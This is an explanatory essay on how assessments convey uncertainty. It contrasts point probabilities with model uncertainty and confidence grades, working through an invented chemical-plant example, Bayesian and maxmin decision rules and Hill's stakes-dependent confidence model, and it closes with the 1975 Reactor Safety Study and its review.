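# Single Probabilities, Model Uncertainty and Graded Confidence in Scientific Assessments

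## What a probability says and what it leaves out

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge a body of evidence for people who have a decision to make. Such assessments cover the safety of nuclear reactors, the future climate, the weapons programmes of other states, the effects of medicines and, more recently, the dangers of AI. Many state their findings as probabilities, which are compact and easy to compare. People have long disagreed about how much of the experts' knowledge a probability conveys.

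Suppose an engineer reports a 5% chance that a chemical plant will have a serious accident next year, based on the records of plants of the same design. Those plants have operated for a combined 2,000 years, and 100 of those years included a serious accident. A colleague reports on a plant of a new design that nobody has yet operated. There are two rival models of how such a plant could fail. One gives a 1% chance of a serious accident next year, and the other gives 9%. The colleague has no reason to prefer either model, so takes the average and also reports 5%. A board that receives only the two figures cannot tell that one is based on accident records and the other on the average of two conflicting models.

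### The doubts behind a number

Both engineers have given a *point probability*, a single number for the chance of an event, without a range or a statement of its basis. The new plant's 5% is subject to two sorts of doubt. The first is about each model's inputs, such as how often a valve sticks, and the engineers can reduce it by testing more valves. The second, *model uncertainty*, is doubt about whether the model or argument that produced a number is right. If one model assumes that valves fail one at a time and the other assumes that a fire disables them all at once, a better estimate of how often a single valve sticks will not settle which model to believe.

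The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed air pollutants, contains a real example of the same split. Inspectors can measure how much of a chemical is in the air, but whether there is a dose below which it causes no cancer depends on which theory of cancer is correct. The EPA generally assumed that there is no such dose. The council's committee held that data cannot quantify this kind of uncertainty, so any probability attached to it will probably be someone's judgment. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg work through a business example, in which insurers price hurricane cover using several competing models.

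Forecasting from the accident record still involves some model uncertainty. The record supports a 5% forecast only if next year resembles the recorded years and this plant resembles the others. The 2,000 years of experience are at least a partial test of those assumptions.

The word "probability" covers two ideas. One is chance in the world. A radium atom, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and most people would take that as a fact about radium. The other is degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), an article on intelligence analysis, describes a way to measure it. A person chooses between two bets for the same prize, one that wins if a certain foreign leader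 falls by the end of the year and one that wins if a marble drawn from an urn is red. The share of red marbles is adjusted until the person no longer cares which bet to take, and that share is the person's probability that the leader will fall. The 5% from the accident record is close to a chance in the world, but the averaged 5% can only be a degree of belief, because if either model is right the chance is 1% or 9%.

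*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) uses a coin toss to show that an outcome, its probability and the model behind it can all be uncertain at once. After the coin has been flipped and covered unseen, the outcome is settled, and "one half" describes the observer's ignorance of it. That number is slightly uncertain too, because a coin that starts heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time. And if the coin came from a trickster, it may have two heads, in which case the model of a fair toss is wrong. How far to trust the model depends on evidence about the trickster, and van der Bles and colleagues do not think that trust can easily be expressed as a number.

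Many assessments therefore make two separate statements. *Likelihood* is the stated chance that an outcome occurs or a finding is true. (Statisticians also use the word more narrowly, for how probable the data would be if a hypothesis held.) *Confidence* is a grade for how good and how consistent the basis of the finding is. In a criminal trial, likelihood would concern the defendant's guilt, and confidence would concern the credibility of the witnesses. Either can vary while the other stays the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* that an analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning after a rigorous study of an even race, or because the analyst has not studied the race at all. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is very different from the chance of drawing an ace, but the basis for both estimates is equally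 good.

A good track record does not distinguish the two engineers either. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. Suppose the colleague averaged the 1% and 9% models for a hundred unrelated new plants, and the 1% model was right for half of them and the 9% model for the rest. About five plants would have accidents, so the colleague would look well calibrated even though the true chance at each plant was either 1% or 9%, not the stated 5%.

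### Four ways of reporting

The same two forecasts can reach a reader in several forms.

| Form of report | Plant with an accident record | New plant with two models |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 5% | 5% |
| A range or distribution | 4% to 6% | 1% to 9%; or 1% and 9%, equally probable |
| A number with a confidence grade | 5%, high confidence | 5%, low confidence |
| A confidence grade alone | No accident expected, high confidence | No accident expected, low confidence |

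Medical risk figures often come with no statement of uncertainty. An online heart-risk calculator cited by van der Bles and colleagues gives only a single figure, 12.3%, for a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Their nine-step scale of ways to express uncertainty starts with a full probability distribution. Giving a figure without mentioning uncertainty is the eighth step, and denying that any uncertainty exists is the ninth.

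A range adds information, but it can also mislead. "4% to 6%" is roughly the interval a statistician would compute from 100 accident years in 2,000. "1% to 9%" suggests that the chance could lie anywhere in between, when neither model allows 5%. Listing both values with their weights, which is a very small distribution, fixes this but takes a longer sentence. A range of probabilities for one event also differs from a range of outcomes. India's 2014 tiger survey, for example, gave a range of outcomes: it put the population between 1,945 and 2,491, and any number in between could be the true one. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to condense a range of probabilities for one event into a single figure, but they say nobody should do the same to a range of outcomes.

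An assessment can report both likelihood and confidence by attaching a confidence grade to a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a form of this approach, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill ask in *Climate Change Assessments* how a decision maker should use the result. The grade is coarse, since "low confidence" might mean that the data are thin, that the experts disagree, or that new evidence could soon overturn the estimate, and these call for different responses.

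A confidence grade is easiest to misread when it is given without a probability. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites a US intelligence estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would be unable to make enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. They gave no likelihood, and a reader may well mistake the grade for one. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has had similar trouble with its category "carcinogenic to humans", which includes both processed meat and cigarettes because the evidence linking them to cancer is about equally strong. The category doesn't show how much cancer either of them causes.

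### Acting, waiting and defending the choice

The readers of these reports include ministers, regulators, military commanders, clinicians and company boards. They have to decide whether to act, and a probability alone may be enough for that decision. For example, a board that would close a plant at any risk above 3% would close it given either of the 5% forecasts.

But often they can also wait for more evidence. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) repeats a clinical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient arriving at a specialist clinic may have a 10% chance of gastric cancer simply because that is the rate among people sent there. The doctor will want to ask many questions before deciding on an endoscopy. The figure may still be 10% afterwards, but an endoscopy may now be reasonable because more questions would not change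 the figure much.

Friedman and Zeckhauser build a reporting method on this point. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%, and Obama complained that the discussion had left him more confused. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have had the analysts give one figure and its "responsiveness", which is how far it might move within a set time. In one report they sketch, the chance is 70% and a month of further work would leave it at 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, the chance is also 70%, but a month of further work has a 35% chance of proving that bin Laden is there and a 15% chance of proving that he is not. A president has far more reason to wait in the second case. The chemical plants differ in the same way. One more year of records would barely shift the old plant's 5%, but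 a test that decided between the two models would change the new plant's 5% to 1% or 9%.

Low confidence alone is not a reason to wait for more study. Friedman and Zeckhauser's example is the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any answer is speculative and experts can reasonably disagree, but more study is unlikely to change many minds in time to matter.

Decision makers also have to defend their choices, sometimes years later. In 2007 the CIA director Michael Hayden told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that the agency had only low confidence in this judgment because it could not find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was very hard to show with a low-confidence judgment, and he declined to strike. There were other reasons to wait, since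 the reactor was years from producing weapons material and a delay would do little harm. Still, if Hayden had said only "almost certain", he would have left out the low confidence that Bush cited.

Civilian officials often have to answer to auditors and courts. The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) requires government analysts to describe the limits on the use of their work, and lists Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the National Audit Office among those who may scrutinise it. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) says that an agency also needs a record of the uncertainty when it revisits an old decision. It found that the EPA did analyse uncertainty but often put the results in appendixes, so the ranges did not always reach the summary tables. Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012) adds that leaders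 who do not know how firm their science is may see political opponents attack weaknesses they never suspected.

Some evidence suggests that officials treat these needs as distinct. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College short scenarios, including one about a raid to free hostages who had a 60% or a 75% chance of being in a certain compound. They randomly varied how reliable the evidence was, how much the analysts disagreed and whether further work could change the estimate. Each of these affected the answers separately from the probability. The prospect of new information affected willingness to delay twice as much as it affected any other answer. Written scenarios leave out most of the pressure of a real decision, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against assuming the effects would be the same size in the real world.

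### Two theses

One view is that a single number conceals how well a risk is understood. The National Research Council committee took this view for cases of serious model uncertainty, where it thought that a single number, or even a range, might be undesirable. It wanted risk managers to receive a written explanation along with the figures, covering any plausible rival assumption, the reasons for it and its effect on the estimate. For the new chemical plant, that means telling the board about both models.

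Philosophers make the more general point that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a fair coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has seen tossed. Symmetry suggests a probability of one half for both, but only the fair coin's figure is supported by evidence. John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity the "weight" of the evidence, and held that a new fact may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. Defenders of *imprecise probability*, which replaces a single probability with a set or range, would keep one half for the fair coin and assign the unknown coin the whole range from 0 to 1. Smith reports that over the last half century many philosophers have come to think that single probabilities cannot adequately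 represent evidence.

The opposing view is that a good probability already includes the uncertainty. The colleague who averaged the two models has already included the doubt about which one is right in the 5%, so a board that adjusts the figure because confidence is low counts that doubt twice. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a point estimate, whether or not the analyst states one. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), on judging the predictions of machine-learning systems, notes that the standard decision rule, which is to pick the action with the best average outcome, needs only a single distribution. A single distribution is also much easier to explain than a distribution over distributions.

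Pearl goes further and argues that ordinary probability models already contain confidence, so it needs no separate notation. Suppose a coin minted in a crooked gambler's basement has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of having a 60% probability of heads, and a 10% chance of having a 60% probability of tails. Overall, the probability of heads is one half, the same as for an ordinary coin. But the model also lets us calculate how far that probability would move if the gambler told us whether the coin was biased and which way, whereas no likely discovery would move it for the ordinary coin. For Pearl, confidence is higher when the values the probability could move to are less spread out.

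This is a claim about the whole model, but a minister who is told "5%" does not receive the model. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser address this by asking analysts to report responsiveness alongside the estimate. They argue that the quality of the evidence should otherwise have little influence on the decision. In a later article, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, they give evidence quality a larger role. Standard decision theory still has no direct use for it, they write, but it affects whether a government can justify doing harm. Their examples include Bush's refusal to strike in Syria and the rule that juries should not convict on hearsay, however sure they feel of the defendant's guilt.

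## Whether one number is enough for a decision

Suppose the board can buy a safeguard for either of the two chemical plants. The safeguard costs $3 million and for one year prevents the $100 million loss that a serious accident would cause. Both engineers have reported a 5% probability of such an accident, one from accident records and the other from averaging two models. A board that knew how each engineer reached 5% might treat the two plants differently.

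### One choice, made now

Bayesians reply that for a single choice made now, it should not. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) describes their position before criticising it. On this view, a rational person has one probability for every event and picks the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose every million dollars is worth the same to the board. Without the safeguard, the old plant has an expected loss of 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. The safeguard costs $3 million, so the board should buy it.

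At the new plant, the expected loss is 1 if the 1% model is right and 9 if the 9% model is right. The colleague gives each model an even chance, so the overall expected loss is again 5. The board can average the losses or the probabilities, and the answer is the same:

½ × (0.01 × 100) + ½ × (0.09 × 100) = (½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.09) × 100 = 5

This holds for any number of models with any weights. Bradley and colleagues note that someone who weights each model's expected utility by their confidence in that model makes the same choices as someone who starts with the averaged probability. At either plant, the board should pay up to 5, and the actual price is worth paying at any probability above 3%.

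A well-known argument for single probabilities concerns bets. Suppose someone will pay 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if the plant has an accident, and 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so if they buy both, they spend 110 to get 100. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. If people must buy and sell each ticket at the same price, they can avoid Dutch books only if their prices obey the laws of probability.

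Hill acknowledges that the Bayesian method also lets a public body divide the work conveniently. Experts supply the probabilities, and policy makers decide how bad each outcome would be. Some philosophers would keep to the method even where the evidence is poor. Bradley and colleagues quote John Broome, who advises climate policy makers who lack firm probabilities to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

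### Where the two forecasts part

The forecasts stop being equivalent if the board can first run a test that decides between the new plant's two models. If the test favoured the 1% model, the board would skip the safeguard and face an expected loss of 1. If it favoured the 9% model, the board would buy the safeguard for 3. The two results are equally likely, so the board expects to lose 2 with the test, compared with 3 if it buys the safeguard today. The difference of 1 is the *value of information*, which is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision maker answers a question first. The board should pay up to that amount for the test.

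For the old plant, the board has no rival models to test. Further study might show that the plant's true accident rate is 4% or 6% instead of 5%, but the board would buy the safeguard at any of these rates, so it would gain nothing from the study.

A new accident would also change the two forecasts by different amounts. Suppose the new plant has an accident in its first year. An accident is nine times as probable under the 9% model as under the 1% model, so the chance that the 9% model is right rises from 50% to 90%. The estimate for the following year becomes 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 1%, or 8.2%. At the old plant, one more accident brings the record to 101 in 2,001 years, and the estimate stays at about 5%.

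New evidence can change an estimate without changing the board's decision. A first year without an accident would lower the new plant's estimate to 4.8%, and a first year with one would raise it to 8.2%. Both are above 3%, so the board would buy the safeguard either way and gains nothing by waiting a year. It would take 14 accident-free years in a row to bring the estimate below 3%.

A third difference appears when a company owns several plants. Suppose it has ten of the old design, each with an independent 5% chance of an accident in a year. The chance of two or more accidents that year is about 8.6%. If it instead has ten of the new design, and the same model is right for all of them, the chance is about 0.4% under one model and 22.5% under the other, which averages to 11.5%. The expected number of accidents per year is 0.5 for both designs, but an insurer that could survive one payout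 but not two would want to know which design it was covering.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Most the board should pay for the safeguard now | 5 | 5 |
| Value of learning the true model first | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate after one accident | about 5% | 8.2% |
| Chance of two or more accidents at ten plants | 8.6% | 11.5% |

Bayesian theory can handle all of this. A Bayesian who remembers both models and their weights can calculate every figure in the table, much as Pearl does with the gambler's coin. A board that receives only "5%" can make the first decision in the table correctly but can't work out the other three rows. Friedman and Zeckhauser's "responsiveness" would supply some of the missing information, and the two models with their weights would supply all of it.

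### Doubts about the single number itself

All the figures for the new plant assume equal weights for the two models, which the colleague chose only for lack of a reason to prefer either. If the 9% model had a weight of 20% instead, the estimate would be 2.6% and the board should not buy the safeguard. A critic can fairly ask why 50% is a better weight than 20%.

Defenders of imprecise probability argue that some evidence does not justify any single number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) rejects their view but gives an example of the kind of case they have in mind. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, because there are no statistics to consult and no symmetry to appeal to. More computing power would not help,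 because the evidence is too unspecific. Keynes thought the same about the price of copper twenty years ahead. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, holds that people with incomplete or ambiguous evidence should keep every probability that the evidence does not exclude.

The best-known support for this view comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments about urns. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use a version with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. A person can bet on various colours for a prize of 10.

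| The bet wins if the ball is | Winning balls | Lowest expected prize |
|---|---|---|
| black | 40 | 3.33 |
| red | 0 to 80 | 0 |
| black or yellow | 40 to 120 | 3.33 |
| red or yellow | 80 | 6.67 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black is more probable than red, and the second implies the reverse, since both of its bets include yellow. Both preferred bets have known odds. Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in a survey, describe it as ubiquitous in the real world. It is less consistent when people stand to lose money, as the board does, and some experiments with losses have found the opposite preference.

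The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a decision rule in 1989 that permits these choices. The decision maker starts with a set C of probabilities, works out the expected utility of each option under every member of the set, and judges the option by the lowest result:

V(option) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the option's expected utility under p

This is called the *maxmin* rule because it selects the option with the highest minimum. When the set contains every mixture of red and yellow, applying the rule to the urn gives the values in the last column of the table, so it selects both of the popular choices.

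When the safeguard's price is 3, the maxmin rule leads to the same decision as the Bayesian one. Suppose the set of probabilities runs from 4% to 6% for the old plant and from 1% to 9% for the new one. Without the safeguard, the worst expected loss is then 6 at the old plant and 9 at the new one, so a maxmin board should buy it for both. If the price rises to 7, a Bayesian board buys the safeguard for neither plant, while a maxmin board still buys it for the new one.

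A Bayesian will object that this wastes money, because a company with a hundred unrelated new plants would spend 700 a year on safeguards to prevent average losses of 500. But the figure of 500 assumes that the 1% model is right for about half the plants, and the colleague has no evidence for this. If the 9% model were right for nearly all of them, the average losses would be close to 900, which is more than the safeguards cost.

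The Dutch book argument does not rule out ranges either. Hill describes an urn of 100 balls, of which at least 10 are black and at least 20 are white. A cautious person might pay at most $100,000 for a ticket that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, and refuse to sell it for less than $800,000. People who set their prices by a range of probabilities are also safe from Dutch books. The original argument excluded them only by assuming that everyone buys and sells at the same price, and Hill sees no reason why a rational person must do so.

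### Can people with imprecise probabilities act sensibly over time?

Elga thinks a range of probabilities cannot adequately guide decisions, and argues from two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A person knows in advance that she will be offered Bet A and then Bet B, and she learns nothing about the weather in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to decline both.

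Someone with a single probability of rain will never turn down both bets, because A is attractive at any probability below 60% and B at any above 40%. But suppose a person's probability of rain is the range from 10% to 80%. Each bet is attractive at some probabilities in that range and unattractive at others, so many rules for imprecise probabilities make each bet optional, and the person may turn down both. A stricter rule could prevent this, for instance by requiring the person to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. Then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to them. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it is odd for it to fix an exact price.

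Elga originally counted maxmin among the rules that fail this test, but withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maxmin bettor who has declined A will also decline B, but one who has taken A will take B, since that turns a possible loss of $10 into a certain gain of $5. A bettor who looks ahead therefore takes A, because taking it leads to $5 and declining it leads to nothing. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) defends imprecise probabilities more generally, arguing that people who have them can make reasonable sequences of decisions and that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong.

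In his correction, Elga mentions a different problem with maxmin, which is that following it sometimes means paying to avoid relevant information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein emphasize this problem. In their urn, a maxmin bettor prefers "red or yellow", with its known two-thirds chance, to "black or yellow". Suppose the bettor will first learn whether the ball is yellow and may then choose between red and black. If it is not yellow, the chance of red could be anywhere from 0 to two-thirds, and the chance of black anywhere from one-third to 1. Black has the higher minimum, so the bettor switches to black. Before the bettor learns anything, this plan is equivalent to betting on "black or yellow", which has a worst-case value of 3.33 instead of 6.67. A bettor who foresees the switch would pay up to 3.33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

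The bettor could avoid this by sticking to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that doing so also has an odd result. Suppose the bettor may pay a fee to make yellow a winning colour, and will then choose between red and black if the ball is not yellow. With a fee of 3, the best plan under maxmin is to pay it and choose red. With a fee of 4, the best plan is to refuse and choose black. By the time the bettor chooses between red and black, they know the ball is not yellow, and the fee has no bearing on which of the other colours it is. Sticking to the plan therefore means letting a sunk cost affect the choice, which economics students are taught not to do.

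Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the bettor avoids the news because they cannot make a binding commitment, not because they dislike information as such. Anyone who could commit in advance to a plan for every possible piece of news would never be worse off for receiving it, because they could plan to ignore it. A bettor who cannot commit has to weigh the benefit of knowing more against the risk of later abandoning the plan that looks best now. Siniscalchi accepts that people with Ellsberg's preferences cannot always carry out their original plans and also decide at each point only by what is still possible, but sees no basic principle of rationality by which they should be embarrassed by this.

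This reply works better as an explanation of the behaviour than as a reason to adopt it. A plant's board that paid not to see a test result would have trouble defending that to an auditor, even if it could show that it was trying to stop itself from abandoning a plan later. On the other side, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account of Ellsberg's choices is only partly reassuring. They suggest that people are wary of unknown odds because in ordinary life the person offering a bet may have rigged it, and that people stay wary out of habit in experiments where rigging is impossible. The physics of a chemical plant cannot be rigged either, but the firm selling a new design may well have chosen which model to show the board.

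The objections also do not help the colleague choose weights for the two models. In their 2009 *Rejoinder* to critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian methods leave basic questions unanswered, such as what makes a belief reasonable.

### Letting the stakes set the range

A more practical drawback of the maxmin rule is that it is equally cautious whatever the stakes. If a person's probability range for drawing black from an unknown urn runs from 0 to 1, a bet on black is worth nothing to them under maxmin, whether the prize is one dollar or a billion. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes a model in which the range depends on the stakes. Its guiding principle is that the more important a decision is, the more confidence a belief needs to play a part in it.

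Hill introduces the idea with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory. Its fumes could damage nearby maize, and the experts, with some disagreement, put the chance of the fumes reaching the fields at no more than 1 in 100,000. The governor accepts the estimate and approves the factory. The project falls through, and a developer proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance of its pollen reaching the other fields is the same, since it depends on the same weather, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times greater. The governor now hesitates to rely on the experts' figure.

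Expected utility and maxmin both rule out this hesitation, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand does not change which option comes out best. Hill gives the example of an urn of a million balls. The governor is certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers who have not counted the balls estimate that at most ten are. One bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. Its worst expected value is a gain of $9,989.90 if the governor trusts the advisers, and a loss of $100 if the governor relies only on what is certain. A second bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. Hill thinks it reasonable to trust the advisers and accept the small bet, but to rely only on what is certain and refuse the large one.

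The model has three parts.

1. The experts supply a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next. The smallest contains their best estimate, and larger sets contain probabilities that they consider less plausible but do not wish to rule out. They are more confident in a statement that holds throughout a large set than in one that holds only in a small one. Hill compares the sets to a scientific community. A claim that all the leading scientists accept has some standing, and one that every working scientist accepts has more.
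2. The decision maker judges how much is at stake and how much confidence a decision of that size requires. Hill calls the rule that links the two the "cautiousness coefficient". In the 2013 version of the model, the stakes of an option depend on its worst possible outcome.
3. The decision maker takes the set that matches the required confidence and applies a rule such as maxmin to it. If the set contains only one probability, the result is ordinary expected utility.

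To apply this to the safeguard, suppose the engineers supply the sets below. The old plant's wider ranges are roughly the 68% and 95% confidence intervals from the accident record, and the new plant's are the colleague's judgment. The last two columns give the most the board would pay for the safeguard under maxmin, which is 100 times the highest probability in the set.

| Confidence required | Old plant | New plant | Most to pay, old plant | Most to pay, new plant |
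|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 4.5% to 5.5% | 4% to 6% | 5.5 | 6 |
| High | 4% to 6% | 1% to 9% | 6 | 9 |

At the actual price of $3 million, the board buys the safeguard in every row, so using graded confidence leads to the same decision as using the Bayesian's single number. The decisions for the two plants differ only at prices above $5 million. At $7 million, a board that requires high confidence buys the safeguard only for the new plant. If the same figures were in hundreds of dollars, that board might accept low confidence and would then buy it for neither plant.

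The result also depends on the rule in the third step. Hill describes an alternative to maxmin, a unanimity rule under which the board prefers one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the set. With high confidence required and a price of 3, the board still buys the safeguard at the old plant, because it is worth the price at every probability from 4% to 6%. At the new plant the rule gives no answer, because the safeguard is worth the price at 9% but not at 1%. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) treats this as a real gap in the decision maker's preferences, which appears when confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. A board using maxmin would buy the safeguard at the new plant, while a board using the unanimity rule would be undecided and so have a good reason to pay for the test that would decide between the models.

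Bradley and colleagues chose Hill's model for climate assessments partly because it needs so little information. The "smooth ambiguity" model is another way to be cautious about model uncertainty. It keeps the colleague's even weights but penalises a wide spread of expected losses. For instance, if the board squared each expected loss before averaging, the new plant would score (1² + 9²) / 2 = 41. A certain loss of 6.4 scores about the same, so the board would pay up to 6.4 for the safeguard. This method requires a probability for each model. Hill's model needs only a ranking from more confidence to less, which is all the climate panel's grades provide.

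Bradley and colleagues also like that Hill's model separates facts from values. Under plain maxmin, a report of "3% to 7%" is hard to interpret, because the expert may have evidence against the more extreme figures or may be less worried about being wrong. In Hill's model, the experts supply the sets and the policy makers decide how cautious to be. Two boards with the same evidence can then agree on the facts about the plant but disagree about whether to buy a safeguard at a price of 7.

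Hill's model has some of the same problems with sequences of choices as imprecise probabilities. Hill refers readers to other replies to these problems, and holds that the failings of single probabilities under severe uncertainty outweigh any advantage they have when choices are made over time. The model also does not specify how cautious a board should be, so two boards could use it correctly and never agree.

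It can also be hard to tell which option is cautious. One of Hill's examples is an investor who puts money into a firm with a controversial new vaccine but will not let his daughter take it. The model can explain this, since her health matters more to him than his money and he wants more confidence before risking her health. But going without a vaccine is risky too, and if the disease is dangerous enough, the worst case for refusing could be worse than the worst case for accepting. The safeguard is an easier case because the cost of buying it is certain and it carries no other danger.

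Under this model, an expert who reports a single range has chosen a level of confidence for the reader, and readers with more or less at stake may need a different one. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend answering the same question at more than one level of confidence where the evidence allows. The new plant's engineer could report a chance of 4% to 6% with medium confidence and 1% to 9% with high confidence. Bradley and colleagues accept that nobody could do this for every finding in a large report, and suggest that policy makers tell the experts at the start which levels they will need.

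## Two safety studies of rare disasters: nuclear reactors and the Large Hadron Collider

The two chemical plants are invented, but American engineers faced the new plant's problem with real nuclear reactors. They wanted the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. By 1975 commercial plants of the usual American types had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year) without a core melt. A 1957 government study had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on the probability of such an accident and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

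### A probability built from parts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. They estimated the chance of an accident nobody had seen by breaking it into smaller failures that had already occurred. Similarly, probably nobody has seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but anyone who knows the chance of heads on one toss can calculate that the chance of fifty is about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

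The team drew *event trees* to find the ways a core could melt. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what happens next, branching at each safety system according to whether the system works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. One important path starts with a power cut. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, and the plant needs electricity to remove that heat.

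| Step on the path | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.2 a year | 0.2 |
| The backup cooling pumps fail | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| Grid power does not return within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power does not return in time to run the systems that protect the containment building | 0.5 | 0.000003 |
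| The building bursts from the pressure | 0.6 | 0.000002 |

A core would melt in this way about once in 170,000 reactor-years. In roughly a third of those cases, the building would also burst and release a large amount of radioactivity.

The team took the chance of losing grid power from operating records. For failures too rare to estimate that way, it used *fault trees*, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. This fault tree is for the loss of all electricity to a plant's safety systems. The first three numbers are from the team's illustration, and the last two are invented to complete it.

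- No power for the safety systems: 0.002 (either cause is enough)
  - No direct current: 0.001
  - No alternating current: 0.001 (both causes are necessary)
    - The grid fails: 0.05
    - The diesel generators fail: 0.02

When either cause is enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is nearly right when they are small. When both causes are necessary, engineers multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If whatever brought down the grid always wrecked the diesel generators too, the chance of losing alternating current would be 0.05 instead of 0.001.

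Rasmussen's team looked for such shared causes and found, for instance, that the backup cooling pumps were nearly four times as likely to fail when the grid was down, largely because some of them then relied on a diesel generator that two reactors shared. The failure rates of individual parts were uncertain, often by a factor of 10 or 100, and a computer program combined the parts' ranges into a range for each system.

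The team added up all the paths and put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000). For the hundred reactors they expected by about 1980, the central estimate came to 1 in 200 each year.

### The version for the public

The executive summary answered the question "How likely is a core melt accident?" with the figure of 1 in 20,000 and gave no range. The factor of five appeared in notes under the graphs. The main text concentrated on comparisons, stating that other accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people, and that a hundred reactors were no more likely to kill a thousand people than a meteor was.

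One table listed a person's yearly chance of dying in a car accident as 1 in 4,000 and in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion. The car figure came from 55,791 deaths in one year, and the reactor figure from a long calculation about events that had never happened. The table printed both in the same column, much as the board in the earlier example received two figures of 5%. The reactor figure also left out later deaths from cancer. For the largest accident considered, the main report gave 3,300 early deaths and about 1,500 cancer deaths a year for decades afterwards. The summary included the 3,300 early deaths, but its table of cancers stopped at a smaller accident with 170 a year.

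In a press release at the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". The commission now writes, in its history of the study, that the team presented the low probabilities with "an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings about the summary, the commission appointed a seven-member group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of event trees and fault trees and wanted regulators to use them more. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

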